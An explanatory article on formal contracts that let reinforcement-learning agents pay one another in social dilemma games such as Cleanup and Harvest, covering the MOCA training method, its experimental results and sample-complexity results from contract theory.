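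The rate is also the same whether the river is filthy or almost clean. Removing the first pieces of waste from a saturated river restarts growth in the whole field, while removing the last few may add less than the cleaner could have gained by eating. A θ high enough to draw an agent to a dirty river may therefore keep it cleaning too long. And since the offer is open to everyone, it doesn't assign two agents to clean and three to eat, so the agents have to work out that split themselves.

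### Emergency Merge: paying cars to yield

In Emergency Merge, several cars approach a point where the road narrows, with an ambulance behind them. Vehicles can't drive through one another. Each vehicle loses reward at every step until it passes the merge, but the ambulance loses far more per step than a car. A car that slows down to let the ambulance through is delayed and, without a contract, gets nothing in return.

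Suppose each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. If two cars each wait two steps and save the ambulance three, the group gains 300 − 4 = 296, so the ambulance can easily compensate the cars and still be better off. Under the contract, the ambulance pays each car θ per unit of distance the car is behind it when the ambulance crosses the merge.

To write this contract, the designer had to know whose delay mattered most and that yielding would show up as distance behind the ambulance. But distance is only a proxy for what the ambulance needs. A car one unit behind is as much out of its way as a car ten units behind, yet the second car is paid ten times as much. If each extra unit delays a car by one step, any payment above 1 per unit gives the car a reason to stay further back than helps the ambulance. A flat fee for each car that yields would avoid this, but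 it would pay nothing for slowing down a little, so a learning agent would have to yield completely by chance before it got any benefit.

The contract also fixes who pays. If there were two ambulances, or if a car had its own emergency, the group would need to decide who should give way to whom, which it cannot do by choosing a value of θ.

### A rule that needs less knowledge

A designer who didn't understand how apples grow could still write a one-number contract for Harvest, in which whoever eats an apple, anywhere, transfers θ to the other agents in equal shares. This contract doesn't distinguish harmful picking from harmless picking, but at θ = (n − 1)/n it aligns the agents' interests exactly. With five agents, θ is 0.8, so the eater keeps 0.2 and each of the other four gets 0.2. Every agent then earns a fifth of the group's total, so each maximizes its own reward by maximizing the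 group's.

The same rule works in Cleanup, where an agent at the river would get a fifth of all the apples it made possible. By the standard of Theorem 3.1, this crude rule is better than the hand-built triggers, because it makes the best joint behaviour an equilibrium in both games and the triggers can't guarantee that.

It is hard for agents to learn from, because it has the same drawbacks as training everyone on the group's total reward. The benefit of sparing an apple arrives many steps later, mixed with the effects of everything the other four agents did in the meantime. But under the low-density fine, the agent loses reward on the same step it takes the wrong apple.

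Much of what designers put into these triggers helped the agents learn. The designers worked out which immediate action caused the distant harm and attached the payment to that action, so the agents didn't have to discover the connection.

### Simplified observations

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* also helped its agents in Harvest and Cleanup by simplifying their observations. By contrast, the agents of Hughes and colleagues received a 15-by-15 image with three colour values per square, or 675 numbers, at every step. In its code, the Algorithmic Alignment Lab describes one version of each game as using "manually-designed features" and also offers an image-based version for use with the same contract class.

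Choosing features takes the same kind of knowledge as choosing a trigger, and the two choices have to match. Suppose an agent in Harvest could see where the nearest apple was but not how many others surrounded it, and half the apples it found were protected. Its average reward for eating an apple would be 1 − θ/2, where θ is the fine. It would eat every apple if θ were below 2 and none if θ were above 2. No θ would make it eat only the unprotected apples, as the contract was meant to ensure, even though the contract itself would be sound.

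Success with hand-picked features therefore shows only that agents respond to a well-targeted payment when they are given the relevant facts directly. Agents that had to extract the same facts from an image would have more to learn, and a contract that worked with features could still fail for them.

### Wrong triggers and unknown causes

A small change to the trigger can make a contract useless. Suppose the Cleanup contract paid agents for firing the cleaning beam, which is easier to record than waste removed. At θ = 0.2, an agent could fire the beam for 1,000 steps without removing any waste and earn 200. The other agents would do better to refuse this contract, which would return the group to the original game. Voluntary acceptance therefore limits the damage from a bad trigger, but only after agents have learned that the contract is bad, and it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

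A contract with the right trigger would still fail if the software enforcing it could detect that waste had been removed but not which agent removed it, because the software could not determine whom to pay.

Many of these failures are hard to tell apart because they all leave welfare low after training. The contract's trigger may be wrong, its range may exclude the useful values, the agents may not observe what they need to, or they may need more training. A designer who already understands the game can often guess the cause.

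In all five games, the designer understood the cause of the trouble. Researchers built Harvest and Cleanup as examples of known kinds of dilemma, and their rules make the cause plain. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* acknowledges that not every domain has such a transparent inefficiency. In a warehouse where robots from several firms share the aisles, for example, deliveries might be slower than they should be because of how the robots queue for chargers, which aisles they prefer, or how early they claim a loading bay. With 20 candidate events, a choice between rewarding and fining each one, and five possible cutoffs, a designer would already have 200 rules to consider, each with its own θ.

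The designer could put all 200 rules into the contract space. According to Haupt and colleagues, there is no incentive-based reason to leave any out. But the agents would then have to find the good ones, and they can't judge a rule without learning how everyone behaves under it.

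## How agents learn which contracts to propose and accept

An agent can't tell what a contract is worth from its terms alone. In Cleanup, a payment of 0.2 per piece of waste is valuable only if it leads some agent to clear the river. Agents learn how to respond to a contract by playing under it, but they only play under it if the proposer offers it and the others accept. The proposer therefore needs to know how agents will respond to a contract before they have had a chance to learn.

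Theorem 3.1 avoids this circularity because, in equilibrium, every agent already knows how the game would go under every contract, including those nobody offers. Learning agents start without that knowledge.

In the simplest training method, vanilla contracting, a designer runs a standard learning algorithm on the game with contracts added, so that agents learn to propose, accept and play all at once. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) did this in *Get It in Writing*, the conference version of their paper, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that did better than expected.

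### How a proposer settles on a poor contract

This example uses a simplified version of Cleanup with two agents, A and B, and invented numbers. A makes the offers and stays in the apple field. However dirty the river is, enough apples grow for each agent to eat 10 per episode. B can eat its 10 or spend the episode cleaning. If B clears 300 pieces of waste, A can eat 100 apples.

Early in training, B hasn't learned to clean. It fires its beam at random and clears about 30 pieces, too few to make more apples grow, but A still has to pay for them.

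| Rate A offers per piece | A's return while B acts at random | A's return once B has learned its best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 |

While B acts at random, A does lose more reward by offering a higher rate, so PPO lowers the rate that A offers. B then practises mostly at low rates, where cleaning 300 pieces would earn it about 3 and eating apples earns it 10, so B learns to keep eating apples and A never gets the 40 it could have had.

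This is hard to recover from later. The proposers in these experiments drew each offer from a bell curve, and training adjusted the curve. If A's curve has moved to a centre of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an offer of 0.2 is nine standard deviations away, and in practice A will never make it.

Agents that receive offers can also stop the proposer from learning. If B has a few bad episodes under contracts and learns to refuse them all, every offer leads to the same game without a contract, and A can no longer tell a good offer from a bad one.

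Long games make these problems worse because a proposer makes only one offer per episode. A million training steps contain about a million offers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an episode lasts one move, but 10 million steps contain only 10,000 offers in Cleanup, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Good play under a contract is also much harder to learn in Cleanup. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that vanilla contracting does badly in the harder games partly because agents take longer to learn their best responses, which makes the proposer's early estimates less reliable.

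### Practice under random contracts

An alternative, MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), uses random contracts for the first nine tenths of training. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a contract θ and puts it in force without any agent proposing or accepting it. The agents see θ as part of the state and learn to play with the rewards rᵢ + θᵢ.

The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one learner trains on many reward functions and receives the current one as an input. Here, each contract gives the agents a different objective.

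Drawing contracts at random removes this circular dependence, because how often the agents practise under a contract no longer depends on its early results. In the example, B does better by cleaning than by eating at any rate above about 0.033. If all rates from 0 to 0.2 are equally likely, B has an incentive to learn to clean in five-sixths of its episodes, however much A lost in the first few.

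This phase also produces an estimate of what each contract is worth to each agent. Alongside each policy, PPO trains a value function that predicts the agent's total future reward from the current state. Since θ is part of the state, the prediction at the start of the game, Vᵢ(s₀, θ), estimates agent i's return under contract θ. In vanilla contracting, these estimates are good for contracts the proposer has offered often and poor for the rest. When contracts are drawn at random instead, the estimates don't depend on which ones the proposer tends to offer.

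Agents also need to learn what they would get by refusing, so they must train without a contract too. Christoffersen and colleagues include the null contract, which transfers nothing, in the contract space. But a program that draws θ uniformly from a continuous range will almost never draw exactly 0, so the agents learn to play without a contract mainly from episodes with very small payments. That should do little harm in Cleanup, where a rate of 0.001 hardly changes an agent's incentives. In a game where a tiny payment is enough to change behaviour, the agents could misestimate their payoffs from refusing and accept contracts they should refuse. A designer could guard against this by drawing the null contract in, say, a tenth of the episodes.

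### Training offers and answers with play frozen

In the last tenth of training, MOCA freezes the agents' policies for playing under each contract and trains only how they propose contracts and respond to them.

1. The proposer draws a contract from its current policy.
2. The program works out the probability of acceptance from the other agents' current policies and decides at random, with that probability, whether the contract takes effect.
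3. The agents play an episode with their frozen policies, under the contract if it took effect and under the null contract if not.
4. The program uses the resulting rewards to update how the proposer proposes and how the others answer.

Freezing play keeps the value of each contract fixed while the proposer compares contracts. If play went on changing, the contracts on offer would get more practice than the others and so look better, which is how vanilla contracting goes wrong. With play frozen, the agents face a one-round game with fixed expected payoffs. If P(θ) is the probability that the group accepts θ, agent i expects

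Vᵢ(s₀, 0) + P(θ) × [Vᵢ(s₀, θ) − Vᵢ(s₀, 0)].

The term in brackets is what agent i gains from the contract compared with refusal. The proposer does best by offering a contract that benefits it and that the others are likely to accept. Each of the other agents does best by accepting if its own gain is positive.

However, if every agent must accept, P(θ) is the product of all their acceptance probabilities, so in a large group almost no contract would take effect at first. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore sample only ν of the non-proposing agents for each offer, and only those agents decide whether the contract takes effect. They report results for ν = 2, which did well in all their games. The table gives the chance that a contract takes effect if each agent starts out accepting half of all offers.

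| Agents in the game | Agents that answer | All must accept | Two sampled agents must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% (only one to sample) |
| 4 | 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.8% | 25% |

For Cleanup, the last tenth of 10 million steps is 1,000 episodes. Eight agents with a unanimity rule would initially play under a contract in about 8 of every 1,000 episodes. Sampling raises this to 250.

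The agents also learn faster which contracts to accept when only two of them are sampled to answer. Under unanimity, an agent's answer affects the outcome only if the other six all accept, which happens in about 16 of 1,000 episodes. With two sampled agents, it affects the outcome if the agent is sampled and the other sampled agent accepts, which happens in about 143 of 1,000.

The drawback is that the agents train under a weaker rule than the contract scheme relies on. Suppose one of the seven always refuses a contract that the other six always accept. Under unanimity the contract never takes effect, but with ν = 2 it takes effect whenever the sample leaves out the objector, which is 71% of the time. The proposer may then learn to offer a contract that the group will reject once everyone has a veto. This is unlikely in Cleanup or Harvest, where the contract treats all agents alike. It is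 more plausible in Emergency Merge, where cars still ahead of the ambulance when it crosses have to pay it. The front car may have reason to object when the cars behind it don't.

Freezing play also has a drawback, because the agents get no extra practice under the contract the proposer settles on. They enter the final evaluation with the skill they picked up while practising under all the others. A further round of training under the chosen contract might improve their play. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that the split between nine tenths and one tenth is arbitrary, and a harder game might need a different one.

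### Choosing a contract from the value estimates

The code that the Algorithmic Alignment Lab published includes a second way to choose the contract, called NegotiationSolver. It uses the agents' frozen value functions to find the contract with the highest welfare among those that every agent would accept. In symbols, it maximises

V₁(s₀, θ) + … + V_N(s₀, θ), provided that Vᵢ(s₀, θ) ≥ Vᵢ(s₀, 0) for every agent i.

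This removes the need to train agents to propose contracts and respond to them. Evaluating the value functions for thousands of contracts takes far less time than playing thousands of episodes. The method also applies the unanimity rule in full, so it doesn't need ν.

But agents that use the solver in effect hand the choice of contract to a mediator that maximises the group's total welfare. In the earlier example without signing payments, a selfish proposer chose θ₂, with a welfare of 5.5, whereas the solver would choose θ₁, with a welfare of 6. The agent that would otherwise have proposed may have no reason to agree to use the solver.

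The solver also depends on accurate value estimates, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose 100 contracts would all yield a welfare of 50, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will then be about 62. If some contracts are worse than others, the solver may choose a worse one because its estimate happens to be too high. MOCA's own second phase is less exposed to this problem because it judges offers by the rewards agents actually collect.

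### Results with two, four and eight agents

In experiments from 2022 to 2024, Christoffersen and colleagues tested MOCA and vanilla contracting in the five games of the previous section, each with two, four and eight agents, and ran every setting five times. They compared both methods with three baselines that have no contracts.

- In joint training, a single controller chooses every agent's action to maximise welfare.
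- In separate training, each agent selfishly maximises its own reward.
- In gifting, agents can hand reward to one another at every step. The researchers capped gifts at the largest transfer a contract allowed. In Emergency Merge they lowered the cap to 10 per step, because gifting did better that way.

Training lasted one million steps in the two one-shot games. For the three longer games, *Get It in Writing* gives 10 million steps in its text but 5 million in the caption of its main results. The 10 million figure is a little more likely, because the Algorithmic Alignment Lab recommends it in its instructions for the code.

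| Game | Vanilla contracting | MOCA |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Matches the best possible welfare | Matches the best possible welfare |
| Public Goods | Keeps up with joint training | Falls below joint training, especially in larger groups |
| Harvest | Does poorly in some settings | At least matches joint training with four and eight agents |
| Cleanup | Does well with two agents, poorly with four and eight | At least matches joint training with two, four and eight agents |
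| Emergency Merge | About equal to joint training | About equal to joint training |

The results appear as bar charts with error bars of one standard deviation. Five runs are enough to establish the large gaps, such as the one between contracts and selfish play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not small differences between MOCA and joint training.

MOCA helped most in Cleanup and Harvest with larger groups. In these games, a contract looks worst before agents have practised under it, because an agent must learn a long sequence of moves before a payment for cleaning benefits anyone. In Emergency Merge, where each vehicle controls only its acceleration, vanilla contracting did about as well as MOCA.

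Matching or beating joint training doesn't establish that a method has reached the best welfare, because joint training may still be far from the best outcome after a fixed amount of training. Joint training uses a single controller, which could in principle reproduce anything that separate agents do but has to search through combinations of everyone's actions. With eight actions per agent, two agents have 64 combinations and eight agents have nearly 17 million.

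The Prisoner's Dilemma results with four and eight agents are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. In the n-agent version, each agent gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If only some cooperate, the cooperators get 0 and the defectors get n + 1. With eight agents, total welfare is as follows:

| Agents that cooperate | Welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 4 | 36 |
| 7 | 9 |
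| 8 | 64 |

One cooperator and seven defectors reach a total welfare of 63, almost as much as the 64 from full cooperation. This outcome is stable under any contract with a fine above 1. If the lone cooperator defected, it would get 1 minus the fine, which is less than the 0 it gets now (the fines it receives from the others are the same in both cases). A defector gets 9 minus the fine, and the fine is at most 8, so it still does better than the 0 it would get by cooperating. High welfare in this game therefore shows that agents have escaped universal defection, but not that they have learned to cooperate.

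### Why vanilla contracting did better in Public Goods

Under a good Public Goods contract, agents play well by simply investing everything. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that agents under vanilla contracting happen to learn this early for some of the near-optimal contracts. The proposer then offers those contracts more often, so the early bias that does harm in Cleanup helps here.

The payoffs suggest why random contracts might do harm. Investing one more unit changes an agent's reward by 1.2/n − 1 + θ. If MOCA draws θ evenly between 0 and 1.2, the average fine is 0.6, and the average effect of investing is

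| Agents | Average effect of investing one more unit |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.10 |
| 8 | −0.25 |

At first, an agent doesn't distinguish between contracts, so it learns the action that earns the most on average across them. In a pair it learns to invest, but in a group of four or eight it learns to keep its money. In these larger groups, it must then learn to invest only when the fine is high, with a sharp switch at θ = 0.85 in the group of eight. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it fits the finding that MOCA did worse relative to joint training in larger groups.

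In two-agent Harvest, unlike in the other longer games, separate training reached the highest welfare, above both joint training and contracting, because the field is wide enough for two agents to keep out of each other's way.

The comparison with vanilla contracting also cannot show which part of MOCA caused the improvement. MOCA differs in its random practice, its frozen play and its relaxed acceptance rule, and any of these could matter most. The researchers chose ν = 2 because it worked well in these same games, so a new game might need another value. In the 2024 journal version, Haupt and colleagues still present MOCA as their remedy for the exploration problem.

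### How many episodes each contract gets

All these contracts have one term, the number θ. A contract with more terms could pay one rate for cleaning a dirty river and another for cleaning an almost clean one. MOCA would then have to spread the same amount of training over many more contracts.

In a training run of 10 million steps, the first nine tenths contain 9 million steps, or 9,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. If each term can take ten values, the episodes are divided as follows.

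| Terms in the contract | Possible contracts | Practice episodes per contract | Offers per contract in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 900 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With four terms, the agents would never practise under many of the contracts. If training lasted only 5 million steps, the number given in the caption, every figure in the last two columns would be half as large. The last column is calculated as if the proposer tried all contracts equally often. It won't do so for long, but with three or more terms it has to discard most contracts after at most one trial.

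The amount of practice agents get depends on the length of an episode as well as the number of steps. Emergency Merge episodes last at most 200 steps, so the same 9 million steps give at least 45,000 episodes, or 4.5 for each four-term contract. In a one-shot game, even the one-million-step budget gives 900,000 rounds, or 90 per contract. A designer could therefore use more terms in a short game than in a long one.

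### What agents can carry over between contracts

Agents can also apply what they learn under one contract to similar contracts, which the table doesn't account for. They use one neural network for all contracts, with θ as an input, and such a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. An agent that has learned to clean at a rate of 0.10 will probably clean at 0.11 without further practice. In Harvest, an agent may only need to learn two behaviors, one for fines below 1 and one for fines above it.

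Extra terms also add less to the training agents need if their effects don't depend on one another. However many terms a contract has, each value of each term comes up in about 900 of the 9,000 episodes. Suppose one term pays agents for cleaning the river and another fines them for eating scarce apples. If agents respond to each term in the same way whatever the value of the other, they can learn the two responses separately from the same episodes. But terms often interact. In Harvest, a fine has no effect on an apple that the neighbour cutoff leaves unprotected, and moving the cutoff has no effect if the fine is too small. Agents then need practice with particular combinations of values, and each pair of values comes up in only 90 episodes.

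Contracts have another property that training could exploit. They change the agents' rewards but not how the world responds to their actions. As long as behaviour stays the same, the returns under a different rate follow by arithmetic. Suppose that in one episode of five-agent Cleanup, A eats 30 apples and clears 120 pieces of waste, while the other agents clear 40 between them. A receives 120θ for its own cleaning and pays a quarter of the 40θ that the others earn. Ignoring discounting, its return is

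30 + 110θ,

which is 41 at a rate of 0.1 and 52 at a rate of 0.2. One episode is enough to calculate A's return from this behaviour at every rate. If the contract had four terms, the program would need four such counts instead of 10,000 separate trials.

Recalculating an episode at a different rate doesn't show how A would have behaved at that rate, so agents still have to learn that from practice. PPO also can't directly use recalculated episodes, because it learns from what the current policy does under the contract in force. An algorithm that learns from stored episodes could use them. One such technique, hindsight experience replay, takes an attempt that failed to reach its goal and scores it again as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. Christoffersen and colleagues cite it as a comparison for MOCA.

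They suggest multi-task reinforcement learning for further gains. In this approach, one learner trains on many related tasks and reuses what it learns across them. Here each contract would be a task. Under any Cleanup contract, an agent has to find its way to the river, aim the beam and get back to the apples, and only the decision about when to clean depends on the payment. A network could have a large shared part that learns to move and aim from all 9,000 episodes, and a small part that takes the contract as input and selects actions accordingly. Only the small part would then be limited by the few episodes per contract.

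Sharing can also do harm when tasks call for opposite behaviour. In Public Goods with eight agents, agents learn to invest nothing under about 71% of the random contracts and to invest everything under the rest. A method that shares too much between contracts would make it harder for agents to learn to invest everything under the contracts that call for it.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the number of contract terms while holding the amount of training fixed, so it is unclear how much of the growth in the table agents can avoid. Later work also does not seem to have applied MOCA to contracts with more terms or tried multi-task methods on them. A simple test would be to give the Cleanup contract extra terms that pay for events that never happen. The best contract and the best way to play would stay the same, so any loss of welfare would come from the extra difficulty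 of learning.

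## How fast the cost of learning grows with the number of contract terms

Researchers have measured how extra contract terms slow learning in a simpler problem from economics. A principal, who sets payments but doesn't act in the game, offers a contract to one agent at a time. The agent chooses once per round and already knows its best response to any contract, so only the principal has to learn.

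### Paying by outcome when effort is hidden

In the hidden-action model, the agent picks one of n actions. Each action has a cost to the agent and leads to one of m outcomes with fixed probabilities. Each outcome brings the principal a reward. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so a contract is a list of payments, one per outcome. Payments can't be negative and one action is free, so the agent can always take part without losing.

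Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give this example.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the reward. In this example, the most the principal can earn with a linear contract is 3, which it gets at both α = 1/4 and α = 1/2. At α = 1/4, some effort just becomes worthwhile for the agent, and the principal keeps three quarters of a reward of 4. At α = 1/2, high effort becomes worthwhile, and the principal keeps half of a reward of 6.

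The best contract of any kind pays 3 for the reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects 0.5 from either level of effort and, by assumption, breaks ties in the principal's favour. The principal gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

A linear contract has one number to learn, however many outcomes there are. A bounded contract sets a separate payment for each outcome, between 0 and a cap. Researchers usually set the cap to 1, with rewards on the same scale. An unbounded contract has no cap.

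### Learning from one outcome at a time

Suppose the principal doesn't know the agent's costs or probabilities. In each round it offers a contract, sees one outcome and adjusts its next offer. Its regret over K rounds is the expected profit from always offering the best contract in its class, minus the expected profit from its actual offers. Dividing regret by K gives the average loss per round.

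Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, proved that regret for linear contracts over K rounds grows as K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks as K^(−1/3), reaching 0.1 after about 1,000 rounds if constants and logarithmic factors are ignored.

This rate follows from a rough count. To get within ε of the best profit, the principal can try about 1/ε shares, spaced ε apart. Because outcomes are random, it takes about 1/ε² rounds to distinguish two contracts whose profits differ by ε. With ε = 0.1, the principal tries about 10 shares for about 100 rounds each, or about 1,000 rounds in total.

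With a separate payment for each of the m outcomes, there are more combinations to try. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which action is best for the agent, so only the m − 1 differences between payments matter. Trying 1/ε^(m−1) contracts for 1/ε² rounds each takes 1/ε^(m+1) rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that the best achievable worst-case regret grows at the corresponding rate, K^(m/(m+1)), again up to logarithmic factors.

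| Contracts | Rounds for an average loss of 0.1 | Rounds for an average loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, any number of outcomes | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Bounded, 2 outcomes | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Bounded, 3 outcomes | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Bounded, 5 outcomes | 1 million | 64 million |
| Bounded, 10 outcomes | 100 billion | 200 trillion |

The first two rows match because, with two outcomes, only the difference between the two payments matters. Beyond two outcomes, each extra outcome multiplies the number of rounds by 10 for a loss of 0.1 and by 20 for a loss of 0.05.

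These figures show how quickly learning gets harder as contracts gain terms, but they don't predict how long a real system would take. Ai and colleagues' algorithm uses a grid that can have nearly 14 million points by their formula, for five outcomes at a spacing of 0.1, which is too many to try each once in a million rounds.

Zhu and colleagues earlier gave a lower bound of K^(1−1/(m+2)) for bounded contracts, which would mean 10 million rounds for five outcomes instead of 1 million. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen still quote it in their survey. But Ai and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't establish this rate if m counts all the outcomes. If m in the older formula leaves out the null outcome, which is worth nothing to the principal, the two formulas agree and the tenfold difference disappears. Ai and colleagues also found a gap in the older proof for more than two outcomes,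 where it treats the agent's losses on different payments separately although they add up.

### Why nearby contracts can earn very different profits

The rough count assumed that a contract close to the best one earns nearly as much. In the effort example, that isn't always true.

| Payments for rewards of 0, 1 and 7 | Agent's choice | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | High effort | 3.500 |
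| 0, 0, 2.99 | Some effort | 2.505 |
| 0, 0.01, 3 | Some effort | 2.495 |
| 0, 0.01, 3.04 | High effort | 3.465 |

Lowering one payment by 0.01, or raising the wrong payment by 0.01, makes the agent switch to less effort, which costs the principal more than a quarter of its profit. A principal that tried only contracts on an evenly spaced grid could narrowly miss the best one and never learn how good it was.

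With linear contracts, the principal can avoid this by rounding the share up. A larger share never makes the agent choose an action with a lower expected reward, so the principal loses only the extra share it pays. At α = 0.51 it earns 2.94 instead of 3, but at 0.49 it earns 2.04.

General contracts also have a safe direction, but it is harder to use. Zhu and colleagues showed that profit can't fall much if the principal moves every payment slightly towards the reward for that outcome. The last row of the table shows a 1% move. Since this direction differs between contracts, their method needs a much finer set of trial contracts, and its guarantee for five outcomes corresponds to about 100 billion rounds. Ai and colleagues reduced this to a million by building their grid from contracts combined with the outcome probabilities they lead to. Small errors on that grid cause only small losses,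 even where profit jumps.

### Learning from data on agents

A principal might instead have data on the types of past agents. An agent's type is the cost and outcome probabilities of each of its actions. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) works out how many types a principal needs to see to find a nearly optimal contract.

The pseudo-dimension measures how flexible a class of contracts is. A class shatters a set of agent types if each type can be given a profit target such that, for every subset of the types, some contract in the class meets the targets for that subset and misses the rest. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. A class with a high pseudo-dimension can fit chance patterns in a small sample, so the principal needs more data to choose a contract from it reliably.

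The pseudo-dimension of linear contracts grows only as log n, where n is the number of actions. As the agent's share α rises, the principal's profit from one agent type falls steadily, except where the agent switches to a more valuable action and profit jumps up. There are at most n − 1 such jumps, so profit crosses that type's target at most about 2n times. With k types, the set of targets met can change at most about 2nk times. Shattering the k types requires 2^k different sets, so k can be at most of order log n.

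The table gives the sample sizes, where δ is the chance that the method fails. The last column uses ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and five outcomes, and ignores constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Contracts | Pseudo-dimension | Types needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | log n | (1/ε²) log(1/δ) | 300 |
| Bounded | m log n | (1/ε²)(m + log(1/δ)) | 800 |
| Unbounded | m log n | No finite number is enough | – |

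With ten outcomes, the figure for bounded contracts rises to only 1,300, compared with 100 billion rounds of making offers. This is because a type reveals how that agent would respond to every contract, so the principal can use the same sample to evaluate all of them, whereas an offer reveals only one random outcome under one contract. If every agent has the same type, the principal can calculate the best contract after seeing that type once, but the lower bound for learning from offers still applies.

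*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* also covers a principal that makes repeated offers but sees the agent's type after each round. Over K rounds with m possible outcomes, regret grows as the square root of K for linear contracts and the square root of mK for bounded ones, up to logarithmic factors. With five outcomes, reducing the average loss to 0.1 with bounded contracts takes about 500 rounds instead of a million.

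### Why the size of payments matters

Unbounded contracts have about the same pseudo-dimension as bounded ones, but with three or more outcomes, no algorithm can learn them from a finite sample. For any error below 1/4, no algorithm can guarantee even a small chance of finding a contract whose profit is within that error of the best possible. Pseudo-dimension doesn't measure how much the principal can lose on a single agent.

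Suppose a contract pays 10,000 for some outcome, and one agent in 1,000 always produces that outcome. The contract costs the principal 10 per agent on average, but a sample of 100 agents has a 90% chance of including none who produce it, in which case the contract appears to cost nothing.

The forcing contracts in the proof of Theorem 3.1 cap the fines, but the cap may be high. The standard bound on sample size grows with the square of the largest possible gain or loss. If fines of 200 raise the largest gain or loss from 1 to 200, the bound becomes 40,000 times as large.

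But a low cap can rule out useful contracts. In a case from *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024), the best general contract earns 3/4, but no contract under the cap earns more than 1/2. High payments are useful when signs of effort are rare. If effort costs 0.1 and its only visible effect is an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 rounds, the principal has to pay at least 100 for that outcome.

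### What a linear contract can lose

In the effort example, the best linear contract earns 3 out of a possible 3.5, or 86%. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) shows that the gap can be much larger. If the agent has n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. Here is one version of the paper's construction with three actions.

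| Expected reward | Cost to the agent | Reward minus cost | Smallest share that gets the agent to act | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 98.01 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,997.02 | 2.98 | 0.9999 | 1 |

To get the agent to choose a more valuable action, the principal has to give it almost all of the extra reward, so the principal earns at most 1. With a general contract, the principal can earn nearly 2.98 if the outcome probabilities are suitable.

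Losses this large require extreme differences between actions. If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the best contract can earn at most log H times as much as the best linear one, up to a constant factor. The same bound holds if H is instead the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest.

A designer who moved from linear to monotone contracts would have many more numbers to learn, but the worst case would be almost as bad. Monotone contracts can set a separate payment for each outcome, as long as they never pay less for a better one. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show that the best contract overall can still earn n − 1 times as much as the best monotone contract.

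The principal may also face agents of many types. According to *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022), linear contracts can then fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of types, even if each agent has only two actions. But they come close to the optimum if the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's type.

Linear contracts also protect the principal's profit better when agents find actions the principal didn't know about. Suppose the agent in the effort example discovers a free action that brings the reward of 7 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Under the optimal contract, the new action gives the agent 0.6 instead of 0.5, so it stops making an effort and the principal's profit falls from 3.5 to 0.8. Under a linear contract with a share of 1/2, the new action gives the agent 0.7, less than the 1 it already expects,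 so the principal still earns 3. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a principal who knows only some of the agent's actions gets the best worst-case profit from a linear contract. This is useful with learning agents, which often find behaviour their designers didn't expect.

All these losses are losses of the principal's profit, not of welfare. A linear contract with α = 1 gives the agent the whole reward, so the agent chooses the action with the highest welfare. The principal would earn nothing in the hidden-action model, but it could charge a signing payment in the scheme of Christoffersen and colleagues. In the effort example, the agent would expect 6 − 2 = 4 from the contract and would pay up to 4 to sign it. The principal could therefore earn almost 4, more than the 3.5 from the best contract without a signing payment.

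The hidden-action model rules this out because the agent could pay 4 and then get a reward of only 1. The solution also doesn't extend directly to several agents, since the principal can't give each of them the whole reward.

### When the agent has few actions

The worst cases for bounded contracts give the agent very many actions. In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. If the agent has only a few actions, it can respond in fewer ways, so the principal has less to learn.

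*Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that, for a fixed number of actions, needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes. Its regret over K rounds grows as K^(4/5), so an average loss of 0.1 takes about 100,000 rounds. The general rate for four outcomes is also K^(4/5), so by this measure the algorithm helps only with five or more outcomes. With ten, it would reduce the rounds needed from 100 billion to 100,000, although these figures omit constants that may be large.

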